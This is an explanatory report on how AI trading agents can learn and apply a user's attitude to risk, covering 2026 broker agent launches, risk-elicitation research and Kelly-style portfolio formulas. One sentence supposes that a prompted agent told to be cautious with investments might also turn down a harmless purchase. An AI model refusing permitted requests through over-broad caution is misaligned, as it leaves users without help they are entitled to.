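# Setting risk preferences and limits for AI agents that manage money or make consequential decisions

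## What an agent needs to know about its user's attitude to risk

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as placing orders or making payments. An agent with access to a brokerage account can buy a share fund, while a chatbot can only explain what one is. The fund's future value is uncertain, so the amount the agent buys reflects a risk attitude, meaning how much weight it gives to possible losses against possible gains. The agent acts on some such attitude whether or not its user chose one. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) call an agent's attitude to risk an underappreciated part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their users, their developers and society would want.

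### Agents for retail investors in 2026

Many people used AI for financial advice before they could let it trade. Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, cites a TD Bank finding that the share of Americans using AI to help manage their personal finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year. In 2026, several brokers began letting AI agents place orders.

The trading platform eToro began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate sub-portfolio on 26 March, according to *eToro Lets Investors Delegate Trades to AI Agents* (Kirui, 2026). The sub-portfolio could hold as little as $200. eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* describes an early tester whose agent ran a $1,000 portfolio using the VIX, an index of how much movement traders expect in US shares. The agent moved into defensive holdings when the VIX was above 25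 and back into shares when it was below 20. By July, eToro was also offering agents that customers could copy from others, though not in every country (eToro, 2026).

Five days after eToro's launch, the US broker Public (2026) introduced agents in its app, at first for selected members. Customers describe a strategy in ordinary language, answer follow-up questions and then switch the agent on. All of Public's users had access by August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*.

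Robinhood, a much larger broker, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use external services. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* explains that a connected agent can read the account's balances, positions and order history and can buy and sell shares on its own. Robinhood also launched a virtual credit card for agents that day, and its examples include buying a pair of sneakers once the price drops below $300 (Robinhood, 2026). Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that agents could trade only shares at first, and that Robinhood added options and then crypto over the summer.

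The crypto exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). Its agents could trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In Coinbase's example, the user names a target mix of three cryptocurrencies and has the agent buy more whenever the market drops by 5%, 10% or 15%.

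All of these except Public's required customers to connect their own agent. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, for people with no technical background. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week and could choose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood itself said only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The company said that over 150,000 customers had agent accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The second figure includes lookups as well as trades.

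The older brokers moved more slowly. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server*, from November, describes a pilot that lets selected clients place trades through Anthropic's Claude while they remain involved in the process.

### Why goals and odds do not settle a choice

An agent needs to know its user's attitude to risk, even if it knows what the user wants and can work out the probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues show this with the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is new and fashionable but takes no reservations. Restaurant B is mediocre but takes them. Both diners value a dinner at A more than twice as much as one at B, and both put their chance of getting into A at about 50%. Nate goes to A, while Kate books a table at B.

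Two people can have the same taste in restaurants and judge the odds of getting a table correctly, but differ in how much a possible failure counts against a possible success. An assistant that knew only their rankings of the restaurants and the chance of a table would have no grounds for treating them differently, so it would make the wrong choice for one of them.

An investment example can show the difference in numbers. Maria, an invented investor, has $100,000. She needs $20,000 of it in 18 months and may give an agent the other $80,000. If that $80,000 fell by more than 25%, to below $60,000, she would have to delay her retirement. Cash earns 3% a year. The alternative is a share fund with an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (explained in the next part) of 18%.

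Suppose someone first offers the agent a simpler gamble than the fund, one toss of a fair coin. Heads adds $24,000 to Maria's $80,000, and tails removes $20,000. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. For this toss it is half of $104,000 plus half of $60,000, or $82,000. An agent that maximised expected value would accept, because that is more than the $80,000 Maria already has.

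Most people would hesitate, and one reason is that extra money loses value as a person gets richer. The dollars between $60,000 and $80,000 may decide when Maria retires; the dollars above $80,000 buy things she needs less. Economists express this with a utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person. Expected utility averages these numbers instead of the dollars:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

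Here each p is a probability, each x an amount of money and u(x) the utility of that amount. The result depends on how sharply the utility curve flattens. Two common curves, the square root and the logarithm, give opposite answers to the same coin toss:

| How the user values money | Sure amount worth as much as the toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same | $82,000 | accept |
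| Utility is the square root of the amount | $80,497 | accept |
| Utility is the logarithm of the amount | $78,994 | decline |

All three users want more money and agree that the coin is fair. The risk aversion parameter, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra money loses value to a person. A person with a higher γ accepts less risk.

People disagree about whether a curve of this kind captures everything we mean by caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it does not, and their example of the diners is meant to show this, since the values in it are already utilities. Suppose dinner at B scores 1, dinner at A scores 2.2 and no table scores 0. Going to A then has an expected utility of 1.1, against 1 for B, so under the theory both Kate and Nate should go to A. A defender can reply that Kate values a reliable booking, so B should score higher for her. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge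 that reply but prefer to treat the attitude to risk as separate from utility.

A pair of choices published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 is harder to explain away. In the first, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most now choose the chance of $5 million. Yet in both cases the riskier option gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and no utility curve over money can explain accepting that exchange in one case and rejecting it in the other. A single γ may still summarise what a user wants well enough, but it can miss a particular dread of the worst outcome or liking for certainty, which is one reason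 to let users state some of their wishes in another form.

### What a loss would mean for Maria

Unlike the coin, the share fund has a whole range of possible outcomes. Volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns, measures how widely they scatter around their average. If the fund's returns follow a bell curve, about two years in three will end with a return between −10% and +26%, which would leave Maria's $80,000 between $72,000 and $100,800. The chance that a single year ends below $60,000 is then about 3%. Extreme falls in share markets have been more common than a bell curve implies, so the true chance is probably somewhat higher. The chance that at least one year ends below $60,000 also grows if Maria stays invested for several years.

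Volatility reflects good surprises as well as bad ones, whereas drawdown measures only the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. If Maria's account grew from $80,000 to $100,000 and then dropped to $75,000, its drawdown would be 25%, though she would be only $5,000 below where she began and well above the $60,000 at which her retirement is in question. An agent told to "avoid a 25% loss" could reasonably measure that loss from either the peak or the starting balance.

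Maria's risk tolerance is how much risk she is willing to take, and her risk capacity is how much she can lose without giving up something she needs. The facts of the case determine her capacity fairly well, but not her tolerance. She can afford to lose none of the $20,000 due in 18 months, and up to $20,000 of the rest. But she might lose sleep over a 10% loss that would not harm her plans, or stay calm through a 40% loss that put her retirement out of reach. An agent that considered only her capacity would take more risk than she wants in the first case, and one that considered only her tolerance would take more than she can afford in the second.

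### Preferences, hard limits and hedges

A user can specify an attitude to risk in three ways, and an agent has to treat each of them differently.

A risk preference is how a person weighs possible gains against possible losses. With all $80,000 in the share fund, Maria's expected gain over a year is $6,400; with all of it in cash, the gain is $2,400. Splitting the money equally gives an expected gain of $4,400 and halves the volatility to 9%. If she would give up $2,000 of expected gain for that lower volatility, she has revealed something about her preference, which an agent can apply to choices she never considered. However strong her preference for safety, the agent should accept more risk on her behalf if the extra return is large enough.

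A hard limit is a rule the agent may not break, whatever gain it expects. In one of Robinhood's shopping examples, the agent is told to buy a dog toy "for no more than $30", so paying $31 would break the limit even if the toy were excellent. An agent can always obey a limit on its own actions, such as the size of a trade. It can't guarantee that it will obey "Never let the account fall below $60,000", because that also depends on the market, and prices can jump past the limit before anyone sells. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) describes a loss control, added in November, that stops the agent from placing trades once the portfolio has lost a percentage set by the user, though whatever the portfolio holds at that point can keep losing value.

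A hedge is a position or contract bought to reduce the loss on something else, so it changes the outcomes themselves. Maria's agent could keep the share fund and buy a put option, which gives her the right to sell at an agreed price even if the market has dropped far below it. She pays for the option whether or not the market falls, as she would for insurance. The option is a hedge because it offsets losses on shares she already holds. One of Public's sample instructions has the agent buy same-day options on both a rise and a fall after US shares open badly. For someone who owns no shares, that is a new bet on a large move.

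An agent that receives none of the three still has to decide how to invest the money. If Maria writes only "invest this $80,000 for me", all shares would carry that 3% chance of ending the year below her line, while all cash would forgo $4,000 of expected gain. Every mix in between also implies some view of how bad a loss would be, so there is no neutral portfolio. Robinhood, Coinbase, Public and eToro launched their agents with sample trading instructions that specify targets, triggers and strategies, but none specifies a loss the customer could not accept. Follow-up questions like Public's could reveal that limit, but the ones the company describes deal with timing, triggers and conditions.

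The right source for a missing risk attitude depends on whether the agent is seen as a proxy or an off-the-shelf tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a proxy should replicate its user's risk attitude, while the developer sets or tightly constrains the attitude of an off-the-shelf tool. A retail trading agent has features of both, because it acts in one customer's name and on that customer's instructions but runs on a model that a company trained for general use.

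For Maria, choosing the attitude herself means working through a series of tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Measure how much she can afford to lose and how much risk she wants to take.
2. Turn her preference into a number the agent can use.
3. Set the hard limits, and find out how much expected gain each one costs her.
4. Decide which of the remaining losses are worth paying to hedge.
5. Write all of this into an instruction, then test whether the agent follows it, including when it has to choose its own stakes and goals.
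6. Enforce through ordinary software, the broker or the account whatever must hold even if the agent ignores the instruction.
7. Find another yardstick for decisions that have no money measure.
8. Establish who pays if the agent errs, and decide with that in mind how much to let it do without asking.

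## Measuring how much risk a person can bear and wants to take

Risk capacity depends mostly on dates and amounts, so Maria can work hers out before anyone asks how she feels about risk.

### Maria's risk capacity

The $20,000 that Maria needs in 18 months should stay in cash, where it would grow to about $20,900 at 3% a year. In the share fund, if returns followed a bell curve, she would have about a 29% chance of having less than $20,000 when she needed it.

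To convert the $20,000 that she can afford to lose from the other $80,000 into an amount of shares, she has to decide how bad a market she wants to be able to survive. A fall of one half is a reasonable choice, because US shares lost roughly that much between 2000 and 2002 and again between 2007 and 2009. If shares halve while cash keeps its value, the calculation is:

largest amount in shares = loss she can bear ÷ fall she wants to survive = $20,000 ÷ 0.5 = $40,000

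She therefore has the capacity to hold about half of the $80,000 in shares. Model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, reproduced by Clatterbuck and colleagues, provide a rough check. Between 1970 and 2014, the maximum loss was 14.0% for a portfolio with 30% in shares and 32.3% for one with 60%, with the rest in bonds and cash. Interpolating between the two, a 25% maximum loss corresponds to about 48% in shares.

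This assumes that Maria has other savings for emergencies. If she doesn't, and might have to take $5,000 out of the account for a new boiler, she can afford to lose only $15,000 to the market, and the most she can hold in shares drops to $30,000.

An agent should limit risk to the lower of a person's capacity and willingness to bear it. Suppose Maria tells her agent that she would be happy with 80% in shares, or $64,000. If shares halved, she would be left with $48,000, which is below her $60,000 line, so the agent should hold no more than $40,000 in shares. If she would be comfortable with only $15,000 in shares, the agent should stop there.

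A person's willingness to take risk is harder to measure than their ability to bear it. A method must be valid, meaning it measures the person's attitude to risk and not something else, and reliable, meaning it gives consistent results.

### Questionnaires

Financial advisers usually measure willingness to take risk with a questionnaire. Many firms wrote their own and never published evidence that they worked. Grable and Lytton (1999), in *Financial risk tolerance revisited*, aimed to build one that anybody could use and test. They collected over 100 questions from academic and trade publications, then cut them to 13 by dropping those that seemed to measure something other than financial risk and those whose answers did not fit with the rest.

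In one question, the respondent is on a television game show and can take $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. These answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The last option also has the highest expected value, $5,000, so someone may choose it for that reason without enjoying risk.

Two other questions show how much wording matters. In one, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the other, the respondent receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same choice of final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet many people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second. The scoring rules allow averaging the two answers.

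In *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale*, Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues (2015) analysed 160,279 sets of answers to the scale from a public website. Scores can range from 13 to 47, and the average was 27.5. People's answers to different items were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 (the maximum is 1). People with higher scores held more of their savings in shares, but the correlation was only 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar factors, each extra point was associated with holding 1.4 percentage points more in shares.

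So two people one standard deviation (5.5 points) apart on the scale differed by less than 8 percentage points in their shareholdings. This is partly because capacity to bear risk also affects what people hold, as Kuzniak and colleagues point out. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half were under 25. The scale can sort people into cautious and bold, but it gives an agent little basis for choosing between 45% and 55% in shares.

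### Lottery lists

Many economists distrust answers given with no money at stake and prefer to watch people choose between gambles. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people a list of ten choices between a safer option A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, both options had the same chance of paying the higher prize, and that chance rose from one row to the next. After each person had made all ten choices, a random draw picked one row to play for real money.

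| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | γ of a person who first picks B here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | below −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
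| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | above 1.37 |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff and has a γ of zero, switches to B in row 5, where B's average payoff first exceeds A's. Anyone who switches later accepts a lower average payoff to avoid the 10-cent prize. For example, someone who waits until row 7 chooses A in row 6, even though B pays 51 cents more on average. The last column assumes that the utility of a prize x is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The square-root curve has a γ of 0.5, which corresponds to a switch in row 7, and the logarithm has a γ of 1, which corresponds to a switch in row 9.

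With these small prizes, 66% of subjects were risk averse. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, 56% were risk averse if the prizes were imaginary, compared with 81% if they were real. Of the 93 people who faced both versions, 44 chose more cautiously for real money and only 7 chose less cautiously. If Maria uses an app that has her imagine winning or losing large sums, she will therefore probably seem bolder than she would be with her savings.

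Other economists objected that subjects faced the large real prizes only after filling in earlier lists, so practice could explain some of the added caution. Holt and Laury replied in 2005 with new data that avoided this order effect, and subjects were again more cautious when real stakes were higher.

The lists also have practical drawbacks. In the first round, 28 of the 212 subjects switched back from B to A at least once, which is inconsistent with any single γ. The γ also changed with the stakes. Subjects made 5.2 safe choices on average with the smallest prizes, but 7.2 when Holt and Laury paid 90 times as much. A γ measured with small prizes is therefore a poor guide to how someone wants $80,000 invested.

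### Records of real behaviour

An agent connected to Maria's brokerage account may be able to read her order history. Clatterbuck and colleagues rate this kind of evidence highly because it records the same type of decisions the agent will make and doesn't depend on Maria's memory.

A person's past decisions are hard to interpret. If Maria held on to her shares through a 20% fall, she may be calm about losses, or she may not have looked at her account that month. Grable and Lytton note that a portfolio may reflect an adviser's recommendation rather than the owner's wishes. The records also rarely show which alternatives she considered, and an agent with only a dozen trades to learn from can easily mistake coincidence for preference. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were with a trade after observing it.

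### Asking directly

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, studied a much simpler method. In a survey, about 22,000 adults in Germany rated their willingness to take risks "in general" from 0 to 10. They also rated their willingness to take risks in driving, money, sport, career and health.

Dohmen and colleagues tested whether the answers were related to behaviour by asking 450 other adults the general question and, more than 20 minutes later, having them choose between sure amounts of money and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The participants knew that one in seven of them would receive what they had chosen or won. Those who had called themselves more willing to take risks demanded larger sure amounts before giving up the gamble. This remained true after adjustment for age, gender, income and many other characteristics.

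In the large survey, the general question also helped predict who owned shares, worked for themselves, played sport and smoked, but the question about money was the best predictor of owning shares. A rise of one standard deviation in a person's answer to it was associated with a 34% higher probability that their household owned shares. "How willing are you to take financial risks?" is therefore the better question for an agent that only manages money.

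Clatterbuck and colleagues note that such surveys can also provide a starting estimate for each user, based on the average for people like them, which is then adjusted. Dohmen and colleagues found that women, older people, shorter people and those with less educated parents were less willing to take risks. (Clatterbuck and colleagues reverse the findings on height and parents' education.) But the gap between men and women was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so gender is a poor guide to any one person's willingness to take risks, and using it raises an obvious problem of fairness. The agent can instead ask Maria directly, which takes ten seconds.

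Dohmen and colleagues also estimated γ, using people's wealth and their answers to a hypothetical investment question. Most of their estimates lay between 1 and 10, whereas Holt and Laury's subjects clustered around 0.3 to 0.5. Dohmen and colleagues included the wealth a person already had in their calculation, while Holt and Laury counted only the prizes. An agent can therefore use a γ only if it knows which amounts the γ applies to.

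### How far the methods agree

If all these methods measured the same attitude, people who scored as bold on one would usually score as bold on the others. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each participant spent a day completing 39 measures, including questionnaires, games and gambles (nearly all for real money), and reports of how often they did things such as smoking, drinking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of them repeated all the measures.

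| Type of measure | Average correlation with others of its type | Average correlation with itself after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about willingness to take risks | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Reports of actual risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Games and gambles | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The games and gambles did worst on both counts. Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each game, and the rankings agreed barely more than random ones would have. Results from the games were also almost uncorrelated with those from the questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.06.

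Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, examined six of the games, including Holt and Laury's list. Only 13% of people were classed as risk averse in all six games or risk seeking in all six, compared with about 9% expected by chance. A game in which players turn over cards classed 79% of them as risk seeking, while one in which they pump up a balloon that may burst classed none as risk seeking. Differences in numeracy and measurement error could not explain most of this inconsistency. Pedroni and colleagues suspect that people form a preference as they play, using a strategy that depends on the game.

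Some evidence suggests that people have a general attitude to risk. Dohmen and colleagues found that a single component explained about 60% of the variation in answers to their six questions, but this reflects agreement between similar questions in one survey, not between different methods. Frey and colleagues also found a general factor, which was stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85. It accounted for 61% of the variation their model could explain, but the model explained only 31% of the total. The general factor therefore accounted for about 19% of the total variation, and hardly any of that came from the games.

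Self-reports do best in these comparisons, but people can be consistently wrong about themselves. In a review of the field, Mata, Frey and colleagues noted a lack of studies on whether measured risk preferences predict how people's lives later turn out. No one in the Basel and Berlin study had retirement savings at stake, as Maria does.

### From measurements to an agent's behaviour

Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on this literature in the third paper of their report, on calibrating agents to their users. They distinguish three meanings of "the user's preferences". Stated preferences are the ones a person reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain what the person does, and deep preferences are those that would best serve the person's underlying values. Maria might tell her agent that she can live with large losses, even though she sold everything during the last market fall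 and cares most about retiring on time. An agent that followed her words would keep her investments through the next fall, while one that copied her behaviour would sell them.

They set deep preferences aside as the hardest to discover. If these conflict with what a user says and does, they think developers should deal with it through constraints that the agent does not learn from the user. Choosing between the other two depends partly on how the agent learns:

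| How the agent learns | What it needs | What Maria would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: it copies past decisions or infers the aim behind them | Observed behaviour | Her trading history |
| Prompting: it follows instructions in ordinary language | Self-report | "I'm fairly cautious with money" |
| Preference modelling: it learns to predict which options a person will rate higher | Ratings or choices | Her picks from pairs of portfolios |

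Preference modelling suits people who know what they like when they see it but can't describe it. However, it depends more than the other methods on hypothetical choices between gambles, which Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on. They consider actual behaviour more valid and general self-reports more reliable, which favours imitation and prompting. But a prompted model may apply an instruction too widely. If told to be cautious with investments, it might also turn down a harmless purchase.

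The evidence supports most of this advice, with two qualifications. First, paying real money does not make gambles a good measure. Nearly all the games that did so badly in Frey and colleagues' study paid out, so "actual behaviour" has to mean decisions from a person's life rather than from a paid experiment. Second, hypothetical gambles may be more useful for money than for other matters. *Individual risk attitudes* (Falk, Huffman and colleagues, 2005), an early version of the German study, reported that the standard lottery question failed to predict some behaviours that the general question did predict. The 2009 version adds that the lottery question strongly predicted owning shares.

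Because precise measurement is unreliable, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose sorting users into five broad classes by their answer to the 0-to-10 question: 0–1, 2–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10. Each class gets an agent with a matching risk profile. In their travel example, the most cautious agent gets its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the boldest allows one hour. The agent can then adjust to what the user does, but only within the same area of life, so a habit of arriving at airports at the last minute would not affect how the user's pension is managed. They have not yet tested the scheme on users.

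### Seeing the outcomes before choosing

A number from 0 to 10 may not mean much to Maria until she sees what it could do to her savings. An agent can show her the range of results for several mixes of shares and cash and let her pick one. These are the figures for her $80,000 after one year, assuming a bell curve:

| Share of the $80,000 in the fund | Bad year (1 in 20 are worse) | Average | Good year (1 in 20 are better) | Chance of any loss |
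|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $82,400 | $82,400 | $82,400 | 0% |
| 25% | $77,500 | $83,400 | $89,300 | 17% |
| 50% | $72,600 | $84,400 | $96,200 | 27% |
| 100% | $62,700 | $86,400 | $110,100 | 33% |

Since her capacity stops at 50%, the last row is there only for comparison.

In the Distribution Builder, a tool developed by William Sharpe, Daniel Goldstein and their colleagues, the user places 100 markers, each standing for a 1% chance, at different levels of retirement income. A budget prevents the user from placing them all at the top, so moving some markers up means moving others down. The final arrangement shows which trade-offs the person prefers. The computer then removes markers one at a time until one is left, and its level is the income the user "receives".

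In a 2013 study by Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley, some participants read a description of a risky fund, while others drew possible returns from it one by one and watched them build up into a graph. Those who sampled the returns put more money into the fund and thought a loss less likely. They were no more dissatisfied afterwards with how their investments turned out. This suggests that some of the caution people show towards a written description comes from misjudging the odds, which a display can correct. Because the format of the display can change how much risk people choose, an agent should use the same one each time it asks.

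### A procedure for Maria

Since no single method is good enough, a sensible approach is to combine a few cheap ones and look for agreement.

1. Work out capacity. Keep money with a near date and any emergency reserve in cash, then divide the loss the rest can bear by the market fall to survive. For Maria this gives a ceiling of $40,000 in shares.
2. Ask how willing she is to take financial risks, from 0 to 10, and put her in one of the five classes. If she has ten minutes to spare, add Grable and Lytton's 13 questions.
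3. Show her the table of outcomes and have her choose a mix at or below the ceiling.
4. Ask what she did in the last large market fall, and whether she or someone else made the decision.
5. If the answers point in different directions, ask again a week or two later and use the more cautious answer until then. It's easier to add risk later than to undo a loss.
6. Write down the class, the mix, the ceiling and the date.

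Maria should recalculate her capacity whenever her circumstances change, for example if she loses her job, moves her retirement date or her account balance changes a lot. If her account fell from $80,000 to $70,000, she could afford to lose only another $10,000, and the most she could hold in shares would drop to $20,000.

Her willingness needs checking less often, perhaps once a year and after a major life event. If the question about money is as stable as the average self-report in Frey and colleagues' study, a person's answer will typically change by nearly two points from one time to the next even when her attitude has not changed. A shift from 6 to 5 is therefore no reason to alter the portfolio. A drop of three points or more deserves a conversation. If the drop comes during a market fall, it also deserves a second measurement once prices have settled.

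## Turning a risk preference into a number the agent can use

Suppose Maria has seen the range of outcomes and chosen to keep half of her $80,000 in shares and half in cash. Her choice determines how much her agent should put into one share fund, but not how much it should put into a riskier fund or a trade it has found itself. The agent needs a rule for applying her preference to these other choices. The most common rule uses the risk aversion parameter, γ.

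### What γ measures

The usual utility function for this purpose is:

u(W) = W^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or log W when γ = 1

Here W is a person's wealth. Under this function, the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ W^γ. If Maria's wealth doubled, an extra dollar would be worth half as much to her with a γ of 1, a quarter as much with a γ of 2, and a sixteenth as much with a γ of 4.

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person with such a curve treats the same percentage gamble the same way at any level of wealth. Maria's coin toss offered a gain of 30% or a loss of 25%. Someone with a γ of 1 would decline it whether they had $80,000 or $8 million. This is convenient for an agent, since it doesn't need a new number each time the balance changes. But the curve doesn't quite fit Maria, because her retirement depends on one particular amount, $60,000, and the curve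 has no special point there.

Papers define γ differently, so anyone copying a value from one should copy its formula too. *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (Merton, 1969) uses γ for the exponent in the utility function, so a γ of −1 in that paper corresponds to a γ of 2 in this report.

### From γ to a share of the portfolio

Let w be the fraction of the money invested in the fund, μ the fund's expected return, r the return on cash and σ the fund's volatility. The best w follows in four steps.

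1. The portfolio's expected return is r + w(μ − r). Each extra unit of w swaps cash for the fund and so earns the difference between them.
2. The portfolio's variance, which is its volatility squared, is w²σ².
3. Because the utility curve bends, a loss hurts a little more than an equal gain helps. If wealth changes by a small fraction R, utility changes in proportion to R − ½γR². Over a short period the average of R² is nearly the variance, so the portfolio's score is r + w(μ − r) − ½γw²σ².
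4. Raising w slightly adds expected return at the rate μ − r and adds to the penalty at the rate γwσ². The score is highest where the two are equal:

w = (μ − r) ÷ (γσ²)

The share to hold is the expected return above cash divided by the product of γ and the variance. For Maria's fund that is 0.05 ÷ (γ × 0.0324), or about 154% divided by γ. With a γ of 2, she would hold 77%.

You can read the score as the sure return that Maria would like as much as the portfolio. With a γ of 2, that return is 4.93% a year at the best share, 4.69% with half in the fund and 4.76% with everything in it. Missing the best share by 25 percentage points lowers that return by only about a fifth of a percentage point a year.

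Larger errors in γ do more harm, and they matter because γ is hard to measure in a person. If Maria's γ is 4 and the agent uses 2, it holds twice the right share, and the extra risk cancels the whole benefit of investing, so she would be just as happy with cash. If her γ is 2 and the agent uses 4, she keeps three quarters of the benefit. Overestimating γ therefore does less harm than underestimating it, so an agent unsure of its user's γ should round up.

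Merton proved that the formula is exact if the investor can trade continuously and the fund's price never jumps. The best fraction to hold in the fund then doesn't depend on wealth or on how many years remain, so an agent that followed the formula strictly would hold the same fraction the day before Maria retired as 20 years earlier. But Merton's investor has no income except from investments, and Maria's future wages may justify more risk while she is working.

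The formula also works in reverse. If Maria has already chosen a mix, her γ is (μ − r) ÷ (wσ²), which is about 3.1 for half shares and half cash. The agent can then apply that γ to other investments. If she held a technology fund with an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 30% instead of the share fund, the formula would put 25% of her money in it. Maria's capacity for loss limits her to half in the share fund, so any γ below 3.1 would give a holding above that limit.

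### Kelly betting

The same formula can be derived without knowing how much anyone values money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before bookmakers hear them, though sometimes with errors. Staking everything on each message would maximise the gambler's expected wealth, but the first wrong message would leave the gambler broke. Kelly instead looked for the fraction to stake on each bet that would make the gambler's money grow fastest over many bets.

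The mathematician Edward Thorp used this method at blackjack tables and later in a hedge fund. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 53% of the time and pays even money. The best stake on each toss is 6% of the gambler's current money, which doubles the money in about 385 tosses. Anyone who keeps staking more than about 12% will eventually lose nearly everything, even though every bet is favourable.

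For a fund, the Kelly share is (μ − r) ÷ σ², which is the earlier formula with a γ of 1. Many investors hold only a fraction f of that share, which is the same as having a γ of 1/f, so "half Kelly" means a γ of 2 and "quarter Kelly" a γ of 4. The match is exact only for continuously traded assets. For a single even-money bet with an 80% chance of winning, full Kelly is 60% of the gambler's money and half Kelly is 30%, but a person with a γ of 2 would do best to stake 33%.

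Kelly's rule uses a logarithm because repeated bets multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Kelly did not claim that the rule gives the rational amount to bet whatever a person's tastes, though some people treat it that way. He wrote that a gambler whose wife allowed one dollar a week for betting, with no reinvestment, should maximise expected winnings. He also accepted that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich.

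Maria will stop investing, or at least invest differently, when she retires. By Thorp's formulas, she would need 52 years at full Kelly, 23 at half Kelly, or 17 at quarter Kelly to have an 84% chance of being ahead of cash. She may not live long enough to see full Kelly's long-run advantage. Ziemba (2016) also lists very large bets on short-term opportunities as one of the strategy's bad properties.

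### What each step of safety costs

Long-run growth is lower than expected return because losses and gains compound unevenly. An account that gains 50% and then loses 50% is down 25%, though its average return was zero. Thorp gives formulas for the growth of a portfolio and for its chance of ever suffering a loss of a given size:

growth above cash = w(μ − r) − ½w²σ²

chance of ever falling to a fraction x of what cash would have been worth = x^(2γ−1)

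The second formula applies when the agent chooses w by the γ formula and γ is above ½. For Maria's $80,000 the results are:

| γ | Share in the fund | Long-run growth above cash, per year | Chance of ever being 25% behind cash | Chance of ever being 50% behind cash | Chance of ever falling to $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full Kelly) | 154% | 3.9% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 (half Kelly) | 77% | 2.9% | 42% | 12.5% | 17% |
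| 4 (quarter Kelly) | 39% | 1.7% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The chances of falling behind cash are higher than the chance of falling to $60,000 because cash earns interest. After five years the cash would have grown to about $93,000, so an account 25% behind it would hold nearly $70,000. Comparing with cash roughly allows for inflation, while the last column uses the limit Maria set. None of these figures measures drawdown, which is the fall from the account's highest point. If she stayed invested indefinitely, a 25% drawdown would eventually happen at every γ in the table.

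Moving from a γ of 1 to a γ of 2 gives up a quarter of the growth above cash and cuts the chance of ever being 50% behind from one in two to one in eight. Moving from 2 to 4 gives up somewhat more growth than the first step and nearly removes that chance. After ten years, the median account would hold about $159,000 with a γ of 1, $144,000 with a γ of 2 and $128,000 with a γ of 4, against $108,000 in cash. So Maria would give up about $15,000 at the median for the first step and $16,000 for the second. Thorp reports, from experience with gamblers and investors rather than a survey, that most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something near it.

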